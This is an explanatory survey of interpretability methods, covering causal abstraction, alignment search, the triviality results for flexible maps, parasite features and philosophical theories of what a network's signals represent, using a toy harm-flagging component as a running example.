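Write *s* for *h₁ + h₂* and *t* for *h₃ + h₄*. Then *s* is 0 if the first pair is alike and 1 if it isn't, and *t* does the same for the second pair. A second layer computes *ReLU(s − t)*, *ReLU(t − s)*, *s* and *t*, and the output combines them with the weights 1, 1, −0.99 and −0.99:

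*y = ReLU(|s − t| − 0.99(s + t))*

| First pair | Second pair | *s* | *t* | *y* | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alike | Alike | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Alike | Unlike | 0 | 1 | 0.01 | No |
| Unlike | Alike | 1 | 0 | 0.01 | No |
| Unlike | Unlike | 1 | 1 | 0 | Yes |

The negative weights are needed for the last row. With +0.99, *y* would be 1.98 there and the answer would be wrong.

The alignment matches *B₁* with the pair *h₁* and *h₂*, and translates the pair as 1 if the two are equal and 0 otherwise. It matches *B₂* with the other two units and translates them in the same way. The answer *C* is 1 if *y* is 0. The second layer has no counterpart in the algorithm.

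One test of the alignment uses the base input (1, 1, 0, 1), where only the first pair is alike, so the answer is no, and a source input whose first pair is (1, 0). In the algorithm, replacing *B₁* with its source value of 0 makes both gates 0, so the answer becomes yes. In the network, replacing *h₁* and *h₂* with their source values makes *s* = 1. Since *t* was already 1, *y* becomes 0, so the network's answer also becomes yes. The algorithm and the network also agree on every other swap.

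The alignment also shows why the size of the unit matters. On its own, *h₁* signals that the first object is 1 and the second is 0. But the next layer uses only the sum *h₁ + h₂*, so changing the first pair from (1, 0) to (0, 1) changes both neurons without changing the answer. A more accurate description is that the next layer relies on whether the two objects are the same. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) gives the philosopher Stephen Yablo's example of a bird trained to peck at anything red. If the bird pecks at a crimson target, it is misleading to say that crimson made it peck, because it would have pecked at scarlet too.

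### Distributed alignment search

In the example, every variable had its own neurons. In trained networks the variables usually overlap. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show the problem with a network that computes whether two inputs are both 1:

*h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂* and *h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂*

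The network outputs yes if *h₁ + h₂* is above 1.8, which happens only for the input (1, 1). The obvious algorithm stores each input in a variable and combines the two variables with AND. Suppose we match the first variable with *h₁* and patch both from the run on (1, 1) into the run on (0, 1). The algorithm now has two 1s and outputs yes. The network has *h₁* = 0.60 and *h₂* = 0.94, which sum to 1.54, so it outputs no.

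The algorithm was fine, but we had matched it with the wrong units. These weights rotate the inputs by 20 degrees. If we rotate the activation back before the swap, its coordinates are *x₁* and *x₂*. Swapping the first coordinate and rotating forward again gives the activation for (1, 1), and the network outputs yes.

Distributed alignment search looks for such a rotation by training. The researcher proposes an algorithm, picks a layer, and decides how many dimensions to give each variable. Then she repeats these steps with the network's own weights frozen:

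1. Pick a base input and a source input, and run the algorithm with one variable swapped to find the answer the network should give.
2. Run the network on both inputs and rotate the two activations.
3. Copy the variable's dimensions from the source into the base, rotate back, and let the network finish.
4. Adjust the rotation to make the desired answer more likely.

The score, interchange intervention accuracy, is how often the network and the algorithm give the same answer after a swap on a new pair of inputs. If the base and the source are always the same input, the swap changes nothing and the score is ordinary accuracy.

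Geiger and colleagues trained a network on the task with two pairs and found an alignment that scored 100%. They also scored 100% with a language model that judged whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ in a single word. Their algorithm for this task had a variable for whether the first word entails the second, as "dog" entails "mammal". But they could split the part of the activation that matched this variable into one part for each word. The model had stored the two words there, and later layers could still work out the relation between them. In the network for pairs, the researchers could not split the signal for sameness into signals for the objects. So a perfect score doesn't show whether later layers receive a relation or the items it relates.

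### A map that does the network's work

Rotations are only one kind of alignment map. The definition of causal abstraction also allows more complicated ones, as long as they are reversible. Geiger, Harding and Icard give a second circuit for the two-pair task that shows what can go wrong. It computes *D₁*, which is 1 if the first pair is alike, and *D₂*, the final answer worked out directly from all four inputs. The output *C* copies *D₂*. Nothing in the circuit uses *D₁*, so *D₁* is like the spare strip on the wall in the thermostat example.

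Now describe the circuit with two new variables:

*B₁ = D₁* and *B₂ = XNOR(D₁, D₂)*

This is reversible because *D₂ = XNOR(B₁, B₂)*. On every input, *B₂* is 1 exactly when the second pair is alike, so these variables have the same values as in the original algorithm. They also respond to swaps the same way. If we replace *B₁*, hold *B₂* fixed and translate back, *D₂* takes the value *XNOR(B₁, B₂)*, and the output is what the algorithm predicts.

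The swap works, and the circuit scores 100%, because the map rewrites *D₂* whenever we change *B₁*. The map combines the two variables, and the circuit just copies the result. Patching *D₁* itself has no effect, so the score doesn't show that the circuit's output relies on whether the first pair is alike as a separate step.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that something like this is possible for almost any network. If we allow every reversible map, any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that meets five assumptions:

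1. The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
2. Different inputs give different activations at every layer.
3. At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
4. The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps.
5. The network solves the task.

The theorem covers swaps that use values from real inputs, as in distributed alignment search. Roughly, it works for the same reason as the circuit. The second assumption means that an activation identifies its input, so a map can recover the value of any variable the algorithm would compute. The third means that there is always an activation that produces the algorithm's answer, and the reversed map can send the swapped variables to that activation.

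It would be hard to reject the theorem's conclusion by denying its assumptions. Sutter and colleagues prove that the second assumption almost always holds in transformers before training, if we ignore rounding. The third can fail in theory for models with large vocabularies, but this seems rare in practice. However, the theorem shows only that a map exists, not that anyone could find it from a limited number of examples.

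### Aligning networks that can't do the task

Sutter and colleagues repeated the experiment with two pairs, using a network with three layers of 16 neurons. They compared three kinds of map: groups of neurons, rotations, and reversible neural networks. With rotations, the score for the algorithm that compares each pair fell sharply at the third layer, which suggests that the separate comparisons are no longer available there. With reversible networks, the score was nearly perfect at all three layers, so that conclusion no longer followed.

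They then tried networks with random weights, which had learned nothing. In the best of five attempts, the most flexible maps at the first layer still scored over 80% on new inputs, compared with 50% for guessing.

The exception was an algorithm that copies the first object into a variable and then works out the answer in a single step. All three kinds of map scored about 50% for it, even though the theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists for the trained network. Sutter and colleagues ran further tests and concluded that the activations do seem to encode the first object, but that their reversible networks were too small to use this information. So a perfect map exists in principle for any algorithm, but ordinary experiments cannot yet find one in every case.

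The results are more striking for language models, whose task was to find the indirect object, as in the experiments on GPT-2 small. The algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second of the two people named. The models were Pythia models with 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters.

| Pythia models | Can they do the task? | Alignment with a flexible map |
|---|---|---|
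| All four sizes, random weights | No | Perfect |
| 31M and 70M, trained | No | Good, but worse than before training |
| 160M and 410M, trained | Yes | Near perfect |

The model with 410 million parameters began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map scored nearly 100% at every stage the team tested.

By the strict definition, an untrained model that fails the task doesn't implement the algorithm. If it gives the wrong name for a sentence, patching that sentence's activation into itself doesn't change the output, while the algorithm gives the right name. The perfect score must come from swaps between different sentences, where the map can change the activation to one that produces the right name. A map that does this with random weights has itself learned to do the task. So the score can't show that a network implements an algorithm unless something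 limits the map.

Sutter and colleagues compare this to the dispute about powerful probes, except that here the map may supply a dependence instead of a property.

### Many perfect descriptions

Competing descriptions can also arise without flexible maps. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, found them using only groups of single neurons, in networks small enough to search completely. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

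They first looked for circuits, meaning parts of the network that compute XOR on their own, and found 85 that did so perfectly. They then counted the ways to assign logic gates to each circuit's neurons that fit the activations, and found 536 per circuit on average. Next they took two candidate algorithms and looked for groups of neurons that matched the algorithms' variables under every swap. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

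The choice of description affects which signals we say an output relies on. XOR can be described as "at least one input is 1, but not both" or as "the first input is 1 and the second is 0, or the reverse". On the first description, the output relies on a signal that at least one input is 1. On the second, it relies on signals that indicate which input is 1. If both descriptions pass every test, we can't tell from the tests which signals the output neuron uses.

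The number of descriptions grew quickly with network size. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches rose from 8 to 3,700. Choosing the simplest description did not narrow them to one. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

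The problem is probably smaller in real models than these numbers suggest. Two inputs of 0 or 1 have only four combinations, apart from some added noise, which leaves few cases where one description could fail and another succeed. Some of the circuits may also differ only by a neuron that does nothing. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute several gates at once, the number of descriptions fell, at least up to four gates. A language model has many tasks and inputs, but it also has far more neurons than it needs for any one of them, and nobody has shown that only one description fits. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) assumes that a network and an algorithm can have more than one alignment.

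### Allowing only linear maps

The most popular reply to the triviality theorem is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations. No linear map would make the circuit with the unread *D₁* pass the test. The argument for linear probes also supports this restriction, since most components begin with a linear step. In the Pythia experiment, linear maps came close to a perfect score only once the largest model was fully trained, and their score tracked the model's success at the task. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but say they can't formally justify the intuition. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy, so they too may have computed part of the answer themselves.

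Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, show that linear maps can be misleading in another way. Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first, *g*, is −1 if the subject of a sentence is a man and 1 if it is a woman. The second, *n*, is −1 for a singular subject and 1 for a plural one. The model writes "are" if *n* is positive and "is" otherwise, and it ignores *g*. Now use this linear map:

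*z₁ = g* and *z₂ = n − g*

For "The man next to the counter", *g* and *n* are both −1, so *z₁* = −1 and *z₂* = 0. If we patch in *z₁* = 1 from a sentence about a woman and hold *z₂* at 0, translating back gives *g* = 1 and *n* = 1, and the model writes "are". The verb changes because the map adds the difference in *g* between the two sentences to *n*, an unrelated direction that controls the verb. This wrongly makes it look as if the verb relies on the subject's gender.

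The paper calls the result a parasite feature. It resembles the subspace-patching illusion, but the direction that changes the output can be one the model normally uses. Pure rotations are less likely to produce parasite features. In this example, a patch along any single direction can transfer at most half of the difference in *g* to *n*, which only brings *n* to 0. But rotations can still produce them if the difference in *g* is large enough.

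The team found the gender parasite in a real model, Pythia-1B, using a rotation followed by a linear map on just two dimensions. This result would not fool researchers, who know that English verbs don't agree with gender. The team's other example is more worrying. When Llama 3.1 8B adds 27 and 64, it could compute a signal for carrying the one, and the MIB benchmark had included this signal as a plausible variable. Rotations had failed to find it, but the slightly more flexible map seemed to succeed. Patching in "no carry" from 18 + 11 could change the answer from 91 to 81, as the algorithm predicts.

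They then removed the two dimensions that the map had found. The model's accuracy on addition fell from 99.1% to 98.8%, about the same as when they removed two random dimensions. Nearly half of the sums require a carry, so the model should have failed on many of them if it needed this signal to carry. Later layers might have repaired the damage, as the paper acknowledges. But they could also use the carry signal to change answers by amounts other than ten, which makes no sense as a step in addition.

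The unpatched activations give another check on whether the model uses a signal. In the example with *g* and *n*, sentences about men and sentences about women both start on the "is" side, and only the patch moves one of them across. When the team aligned the number of the subject, a signal that the model does use, singular and plural sentences already lay in the regions that produce singular and plural verbs, respectively.

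Even with linear maps, a successful swap shows only that one direction separates the inputs and that some direction changes the output. To claim that a component relies on the signal, a researcher also has to show that the two are connected when the model runs without patching.

### Demanding natural units

Philosophers discussed the triviality problem long before neural networks became common. In the 1980s and 1990s, Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that almost any object implements almost any program if any mapping from physical states to computational states is allowed. One answer is to accept only natural mappings, and the map that defines *B₂* as the XNOR of *D₁* and *D₂* looks contrived.

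It is hard to say what makes a mapping natural without just listing the ones we like. Geiger, Harding and Icard argue that the interventionist account of causation can't answer this question. A contrived map fully meets that account's standards, because we can use it to work out exactly how to manipulate the network and what will happen when we do. To reject it, we need some further reason.

For claims about a single component, the component's own weights provide a fairly good description of the signal. In the circuit with *D₁* and *D₂*, the output reads only *D₂*, however the signal is redescribed. In the network for pairs, *h₁* and *h₂* have identical outgoing weights, so the next layer reads the two neurons as one signal. In the toy component, the weights are *v*. These facts rule out any map that connects the component to a signal it doesn't read.

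This version of naturalness makes "the component relies on this signal" a much firmer claim, but it answers fewer questions. Weights identify the part of the activation that matters to the component, but an attention head may read 128 dimensions at once, and the weights don't divide those dimensions into variables. They also don't determine whether the signal along *v* is a signal for listed words, violent vocabulary or something nobody has thought of.

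### Judging a description by its predictions

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem but deny that it does much harm. In their view, a network does implement every algorithm that some map can connect to it, but this is a minimal claim, and most such claims explain nothing. We usually want to predict what the system will do on new inputs or after more training, as well as explain the behaviour we have already seen, and a good description helps us do this.

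Suppose a child can do the task with one pair of shapes and one pair of faces. If she is using the algorithm with three gates, she should also be able to do it with a pair of arrows, provided she can tell up from down. If she can't, the signal we described as "these two are the same" was at best a signal for the sameness of faces. The paper cites similar evidence from language models. Huang and colleagues (2025) used linear maps to locate the variables of an algorithm, such as one for deciding whether a price lies between two others. Checking whether those variables were present for a new kind of input, such as prices in a different currency, helped to predict whether the model would answer correctly.

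This criterion handles some of the cases above well. When Sutter, Minder and colleagues trained a flexible map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on another set, the score was low, so the map had evidently learned facts about particular names. The gender parasite fails even sooner, because the algorithm predicts that the model will write "the woman next to the counter are", which the model doesn't do.

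The carry signal is harder to reject. The algorithm that uses it predicts the right answer to every sum, but so does any other correct method of addition, so testing it on a million new sums would not help. The algorithm also predicts that removing the signal would ruin the sums with a carry, and the failure of that prediction counted against the signal. New inputs are useful only if the competing descriptions disagree about them. When the descriptions agree on all ordinary inputs, a researcher has to look at the model's mistakes or intervene.

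This makes the right description depend partly on what we want to predict. A researcher interested only in prices in dollars could accept a description that another researcher, interested in all currencies, must reject. But a claim of reliance already has to name a range of inputs, and whether the description works over that range does not depend on what either researcher wants to predict.

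## When a signal represents something

A signal can carry information about a property and affect the output without representing the property, because the effect may not depend on that information. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives the example of someone who uses a map of Toronto to soak up spilled milk. Similarly, because a model rescales its final vector according to the vector's length, a signal that carries information about harm can shift every logit slightly just by making the vector longer. Any other signal of the same size and at the same angle to the rest of the vector would lengthen it just as much.

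The philosopher William Ramsey complained in 2017 that people now apply the word "representation" to any causal step between a network's input and its output, which he called "an utterly vacuous outlook". If he is right about the usage, saying that a signal represents harm adds nothing to saying that the signal affects the output.

### Harding's three tests

In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, the philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposes that a model's activations represent a property if they carry information about it, the model uses that information to perform a task, and the activations can misrepresent the property. She takes these criteria from the philosophy of cognitive science, and her own contribution is to turn each one into an experiment. She regards the criteria as building blocks for a theory, not a complete definition.

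The experiments need a task, meaning a set of inputs and a score for how good each output is. They also need a place to cut the model in two. The layers before the cut produce an activation *h*, and the layers after it turn *h* into the output.

The activations pass the familiar information test if a probe's average loss on unseen inputs is below some threshold. Harding points out that a single activation carries no information by itself, just as a single code word means nothing without the code. The information belongs to the whole pattern of activations across the task, and a probe is one way of decoding it.

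Testing for use is harder because nobody knows how the later layers decode the pattern. Harding therefore considers every successful probe that could plausibly stand in for them. She might admit only linear probes, for example, and exclude any that are larger than they need to be. She then looks for an intervention that changes *h* to *h′* and meets two conditions:

*H(g(h′)) > H(g(h))* for every such probe *g* for the property

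*D(k(h) ‖ k(h′)) ≈ 0* for every such probe *k* for any other property

*H* is the entropy of a probe's prediction, so the first condition requires the intervention to make the prediction of the property less certain. *D* measures how far apart two predictions are and is 0 when they are identical, so the second condition requires the intervention to leave everything else unchanged. The model uses the information on a given input if this intervention makes the output worse "in an expected way".

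Suppose a model continues "the man with the children" with "is" at 99% probability and "are" at 1%. An intervention that removes information about singular and plural should move both probabilities towards 50%. If the model instead gives "was" 99% and "were" 1%, its output may be worse, but the verb is still correctly singular, so the intervention has probably disturbed something else.

The test for misrepresentation keeps the second condition but replaces the first. The intervention now moves the probes' predictions closer to the truth instead of making them less certain. If the output then improves in an expected way, the original activation misrepresented the property. In Harding's hypothetical example, BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and someone attributes the error to BERT treating "waltzes" as a verb. A researcher would test this explanation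 by pushing the activation towards "noun" and checking whether BERT then gives the sentence a higher probability of being grammatical.

Misrepresenting a property is different from not representing it at all. If BERT's activations carry no information about parts of speech, BERT hasn't misrepresented "waltzes" as a verb, because nothing in it stands for verbs. Ordinary activation patching can't easily distinguish these cases, because the researcher has to assume that the model got the source sentence right.

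Nobody can check every probe and every property, so Harding describes her tests as ideals that real experiments approach to varying degrees. She suggests training several probes for each property and then adjusting the activation in small steps to reduce

*loss of the target probe + Σ λ · (change in each other probe's prediction)*,

where each *λ* sets how much a particular side effect counts. A researcher can also compare the side effects with those of random changes of the same size. Even then she has to choose which other properties to protect, and she may leave out the one that matters.

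### Testing the toy component

The toy component outputs *y = b* (a listed word) and ignores *a* (harm). On its own, the signal *b* carries information about both properties, unless the threshold is very strict. Moving *b* to 0.5 makes probes for both properties uncertain and disrupts the output.

Whether *b* misrepresents anything depends on the task. "How to make a colleague's brakes fail" is harmful but contains no listed word, so *b* and *y* are both 0. Setting *b* to 1 moves the harm probe's reading closer to the correct value and makes the component flag the request. If the task is to flag harmful requests, this improves the output, which suggests that *b* misrepresented harm. If the task is to flag listed words, it makes the output worse, and *b* was correct at 0.

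Strictly, though, this intervention breaks the rule about side effects, because setting *b* to 1 also changes what the probe for listed words predicts. No intervention on *b* can avoid this, since *b* is a single number. Harding accepts that when the information about one property can't be changed without changing the information about another, there may be no fact about which property the activations represent.

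Testing the whole vector *h = a·u + b·v* wouldn't show what *b* represents, because a perfect probe for harm would read the separate signal along *u*, which the component ignores.

### The frog and the pellet

Philosophers have argued for decades about the same problem in frogs. Frogs snap at flies, but also at small, dark pellets that move past them. Part of the frog's brain responds to small, dark, moving things and triggers the snap. If its activity represents food, it misrepresents the pellet, but if it represents small, dark, moving things, it doesn't. Baker and colleagues observe that scientists have known about this part of the brain for decades and still dispute whether its content is closer to "frog food" or "small moving objects".

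Any error also disappears if we make the content broad enough. People often see faces in electrical outlets. Suppose a brain region responds the same way to both. We could say that it represents faces and is wrong about outlets, or that it represents "a face or an outlet" and is never wrong. Likewise, we could say that *b* stands for "either harmful and unlike the request about brakes, or like the one about the poisoned dog". This is a clumsy way of saying "contains a listed word", but clumsiness is not a fault under the formula.

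To decide between the candidates in these cases, a theory of content has to specify some fact beyond when the signal is active. Everyone already agrees about when it is active, so more recordings of it wouldn't settle the question.

### What could fix the content

The main theories name different facts, and they often reach different verdicts on the same signal:

| What fixes the content | The frog's signal | The toy signal *b* |
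|---|---|---|
| What the signal guarantees | Small, dark, moving thing | Listed word |
| What it was selected to respond to | Small, dark, moving thing | Listed word, if anything selected it |
| What has to be there for the response to succeed | Food | Harm, if the purpose is to flag harm |
| Which relations it mirrors | Undetermined | Any yes-or-no property |
| What it does inside the system | Triggers a snap | Triggers a flag |

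Informational theories start from what a signal indicates. According to the philosopher Fred Dretske, a state carries the information that something is so only if the state makes it certain, given suitable background conditions. When *b* = 1, the request is certain to contain a listed word but has only a 95% probability of being harmful. So *b* carries the information that the request contains a listed word, but not that it is harmful. But then *b* can never be wrong, because a signal that guarantees something can't occur without it.

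*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) describes Dretske's solution, which fixes a state's content by what the state indicates at the end of a learning period. The state keeps that content afterward, so it can be mistaken. This doesn't settle the content of *b*, however. Suppose that every request in training was either harmful with a listed word or harmless without one. During training, *b* = 1 then guaranteed both that a request was harmful and that it contained a listed word, so both properties are candidates for the content of *b*.

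Jerry Fodor proposed a different way to choose. A painted mule can make someone think "zebra" only because zebras do, but zebras would do so even if painted mules didn't, so the thought is about zebras. Similarly, harmful requests activate *b* only because they contain listed words. If people stopped using those words in harmful requests, the words would still activate *b* but the requests would not, so *b* stands for listed words. However, every detector works through some cue. Zebras make us think "zebra" through their stripes and shape, so this reasoning seems to make the thought about striped, horse-shaped things, and the thought would then be true of the painted mule.

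On theories based on function, what a state represents depends on its history. On a standard version, a state's function is whatever explains why natural selection favoured it, and the state is wrong when it occurs without the thing it has the function of indicating. Karen Neander looks at what the perceptual system was selected to respond to. Toads have states that fire at small, dark, moving objects, and she takes the states to represent those objects. Ruth Millikan looks instead at whatever acts on the signal and asks what has to be present for the action to do its job. Snapping keeps a frog alive only if it brings in food, so on her account the signal represents food. If the animal snaps at a small, dark pellet moving past, its state is therefore correct on Neander's account but wrong on Millikan's.

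Nicholas Shea's theory also covers learning. He defines a "task function", roughly, as a robust behaviour that selection or learning has stabilised. A state represents the properties it correlates with when those correlations help explain how the system performs that task. If the task is to flag harmful requests, harm is probably a better candidate for *b* than the presence of listed words. The flags succeed because the flagged requests are harmful, and the words help only because they accompany harm.

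Training is an obvious counterpart to natural selection, since a weight survives training partly because it made the outputs better. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that this gives a network's states functions. They concede that mutations are random, while training changes weights in the direction that lowers the loss. But they seem right that this difference doesn't matter, because both processes make it meaningful to say that a state is working normally or going wrong.

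However, the loss often doesn't distinguish between the contents in dispute. Suppose that people labelled the training requests as harmful or harmless. If the data had included many requests like the ones about the brakes and the poisoned dog, the loss would have pushed the component's weights from *v* towards *u*, because *u* gives the right answer on all of them. A component that still has the weights *v* after long training on harm labels was probably never trained on such cases. Without them, the labels match the listed words exactly as well as they match harm, so we can't use the component's training history to work out what *b* is for.

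We could say that the labels were about harm because the labellers were thinking about harm. This settles the matter, but it relies on the thoughts of people outside the network, and most defenders of these theories want an account that doesn't. The toy component has no history, because someone simply wrote it down, so on a strictly historical theory *b* represents nothing, although a trained component with the same weights would behave identically.

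Harding raises a further problem for language models. A model first learns to predict text, is then tuned for other objectives, and then picks up new tasks from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. It is unclear which of these stages gives a signal its function. If it is the first, the function may be to help predict words, and the signal's content may concern only words. Harding avoids the question by letting the researcher specify the task. That is reasonable for an experiment, but it means that whether *b* misrepresents harm or correctly represents listed words can depend on which task the researcher chose.

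Structural theories hold that a set of states represents things by mirroring the relations between them, as a map mirrors the distances between places. Patel and Pavlick tested GPT-3 for this kind of mirroring in a 2022 experiment that Yetman cites, as do Goldstein and Levinstein. They showed the model 60 pairs of colour codes and names from one part of the spectrum, then asked it to name colours from another part. The right name was among its top three answers 34% of the time, against 13% when they paired codes and names at random. They then rotated the whole colour space, so that every code had a new name but the relations between colours stayed the same. The model did about as well, at 36%.

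The rotation was meant to rule out memorised pairs, and it does so fairly well. It also shows that relations alone don't determine which colour a state stands for, since the model used the same relations to connect the names to two different sets of colours. Goldstein and Levinstein accept that several sets of properties can share one structure and that a structural theory needs another theory to supplement it. The toy signal is the extreme case, because it has only two values and so mirrors any property that a request can either have or lack.

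In the last group of theories, what a state represents depends on its role in the system, meaning what produces it and what it affects. These theories work best for states with many connections to each other, such as a signal for "uncle" that interacts with signals for "brother" and "parent". But *b* only sets *y*, and it would do so whether it stood for harm or for listed words. It could just as well be an instruction to flag the request as a description of it.

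A role theorist can extend the role beyond the network. If a flag goes to a human reviewer who treats the request as harmful, that is a reason to say that *b* stands for harm. Harding notes that role theories need such an extension, or a separate account of reference, to explain how states refer to things outside the system. But the content then depends again on causes and purposes in the world, which is where the other theories differ.

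### Information, usable information and used information

Baker and colleagues don't try to pick a winner. They sort the ways in which neuroscientists, computer scientists and philosophers use the word "representation" into three levels:

| Level | What it requires | Does *a* represent harm? | What makes error possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | The state depends statistically on the property | Yes | Nothing |
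| Usable | The information bears on a goal, or is in a format that something could read, or both | Yes | A goal or a limited reader that the researcher assumes |
| Used | The state actually affects later processing or behaviour | Not for this component | The state's part in causing a particular failure |

Their example of a person in prism glasses explains the first entry in the last column. The glasses shift everything she sees, so at first she reaches to the left of a cup that is on the right. We would naturally say that her visual system misrepresents where the cup is. But her brain's activity still depends on the cup's position as closely as before, so it carries just as much information about that position.

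Errors become possible at the second level because the researcher assumes a goal. If she assumes that a region's job is to detect other people, its response to an electrical outlet counts as an error. She could also assume a reader with limited abilities, such as a linear classifier, and count the cases it gets wrong. In both cases, what counts as an error depends on her assumption, and this level offers no way to settle a dispute about that assumption.

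At the third level, she starts from an error, such as a hand closing on empty air, and looks for the internal state that caused it. She may find that the state was correct but the system misused it. For example, a component that computed 1 − *v·h* would flag every request without a listed word. The signal would still identify listed words perfectly, so the errors would come from the component's weights.

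The second level sometimes describes an internal state better than the third. For example, someone who has memorised a foreign phrase without understanding it has an internal state that does very little now but will matter once she learns the language. Causal influence also doesn't determine what a signal represents. Experiments on frogs established long ago that the signal helps to produce the snap, but the dispute over whether it represents food continued.

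Much of the disagreement in earlier experiments looks different once we separate these levels. A probe that recovers the right answer while the model gives the wrong one has found a representation at the second level. Someone who says the model doesn't represent the answer may mean at the third. Baker and colleagues also asked visitors to their poster at a 2024 conference which level they thought at and which they published at. Some published at a lower level than they thought at, and nobody did the reverse. The poll was small and informal, but it gives a reason to check what a paper's experiments support before relying on the word in its title.

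### The case that language models represent things

Yetman argues that language models have representations in a sense strong enough to answer Ramsey. On his account, a state represents a feature if it meets four conditions:

1. The state carries information about the feature.
2. The system can exploit that information.
3. Exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to the feature, meaning behaviour that survives small changes in conditions.
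4. The state plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour.

He claims these are sufficient together, but not that each is necessary. He wants to rule out the alternative of a look-up table, which stores inputs with their outputs and has no output for an input it hasn't stored.

His main evidence is Othello-GPT, a small language model that Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, such as F5 and D6, with no rules or description of the board. The model made legal moves 99.99% of the time. They then retrained it without a quarter of the possible games and tested it on all kinds of games, including those left out. It still made legal moves 99.98% of the time, which a table of stored games couldn't do.

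Yetman looks for evidence beyond behaviour, since a driver who reaches an unfamiliar school may have used a map, tried every road, or happened to make the correct turns. Evidence from inside the model is stronger. Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes to read whether each square was empty, held a disc belonging to the player about to move ("mine"), or held an opponent's disc ("yours"). They then added a vector to the model's activations to flip one square from "yours" to "mine", and the model's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board.

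This is a good case for representation at the level of use, and it helps narrow down what the signal represents. Linear probes failed when the original team looked for black and white discs. A black disc is "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next, and the direction tracks whose disc it is rather than its color. But the experiments don't show that the signal stands for a disc on a board rather than a pattern in lists of moves that determines which moves can follow. Yetman deliberately leaves open whether models represent the world or only text.

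He also rejects Harding's third criterion, misrepresentation, which she includes partly because it should explain failures. Yetman replies that a representation explains neither success nor failure by itself. Someone who reads an accurate map upside down will reliably get lost, while a map that is right only about the highways will serve a driver who stays on them. Both points are correct, but the second example works only because the map is wrong about the other streets. So he needs the idea that a representation can be wrong, even if he doesn't test for it.

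Leaving the test out makes it hard to explain how *b* could be wrong about harm. On Yetman's conditions, *b* represents listed words, and it also seems to represent harm as long as the words and harm occur together reliably enough for the flagging to count as robust. If people with harmful requests start to avoid the listed words, *b* stops representing harm rather than misrepresenting it. Yetman accepts that robustness depends on the environment and on what we want to explain, but most people would say that the filter has started to make mistakes.

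Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found a similar problem in a real model, Meta's LLaMA. They trained probes to separate true statements from false ones using the model's activations. The probes worked well at first, but some did worse than guessing on negated versions of the same statements. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably detected something that merely accompanies truth. Yetman replies that a signal can carry information about one thing by way of another. Cells early in the visual system respond to patterns of light on the retina, but the brain processes their activity as information about objects. This reply is fair when later processing treats the signal as being about objects, for example by correcting for shadows, but the toy component has no later processing that could treat *b* as being about harm.

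Goldstein and Levinstein take up the question that Yetman leaves open, and argue that models represent the world because they meet the main condition of each leading theory of representation. The models' activations carry information, affect the outputs, support familiar kinds of reasoning, mirror the structure of things such as colours, and come from a process like selection. Goldstein and Levinstein answer the objection that a text-only model has never met a cat by saying that cats cause people to write about cats, and that this text shapes the model. A causal link may be long or indirect, as when a barometer represents a storm, though neither causes the other.

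Their survey makes it hard to dismiss the idea in general, but it doesn't show that any particular signal has a particular content. Much of the evidence for the different conditions comes from different systems, including Othello-GPT, GPT-3 and a small network that adds numbers. Even if a signal represents something according to two theories, what it represents may differ between them. A signal that responds to text about cats presumably depends more closely on the text than on the animals, just as *b* depends more closely on listed words than on harm. Fodor's reasoning seems to imply that the signal represents the text. A theory based on success could imply that it represents the animals, if tracking facts about them made the predictions accurate.

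Steering experiments have the same limit. When researchers at Anthropic raised a signal associated with the Golden Gate Bridge to ten times its original value, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations and claimed to be the bridge. Yetman thinks this signal appears to meet all four of his conditions. But it might indicate that the text is about the bridge, or it might work more like an instruction to mention the bridge. Raising it would have much the same effect either way. Yetman discusses only states that describe how things are, not instructions, and the experiment doesn't show which kind this signal is.

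### Whether the dispute is about networks

Some philosophers conclude that there is no further fact to find. On this deflationary view, a network computes certain functions, and we describe its states as representing things because this helps us connect the computation with the ability we want to explain. Frances Egan defends a view of this kind in her 2025 book *Deflating Mental Representation*. On such a view, an engineer who wants to predict the toy component's output can say that *b* represents listed words, a manager who wants to know why the filter missed the request about brakes can say that *b* represents harm poorly, and neither is wrong about the component.

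A deflationary view of representation still limits what content we can assign to a signal, despite the worry that it lets anyone assign any content to anything. A system either has the causal structure that a description attributes to it or it doesn't. Baker and colleagues mention that a security system could use a person's brain waves as a password, regardless of their function in the brain. The pattern would then identify the person for the security system, but this wouldn't tell us what the pattern does for her. Researchers who decode brain activity usually want to know what it does for the person, so they prefer simple decoders. Baker and colleagues think that whether a system has the attributed causal structure still matters even if the question of what "really" counts as a representation doesn't.

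One way to tell whether a disagreement is about networks is to ask whether the two sides expect different results from any experiment. The dispute over whether Othello-GPT was a look-up table or tracked the board was about the network, because the two views predicted different results on the quarter of games left out of its training data. A look-up table should have failed on those games, but Othello-GPT succeeded.

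The dispute about *b*, by contrast, is about which standard to hold the signal to. Suppose two people know the component's formula, the mix of requests and the full record of its training. One says that *b* represents listed words and is always right, while the other says that it represents harm and is wrong on one request in twenty. They will still agree about what happens to *y* on every request, after every intervention, and after any further training. In a case this simple, no measurement of the component could settle their disagreement.

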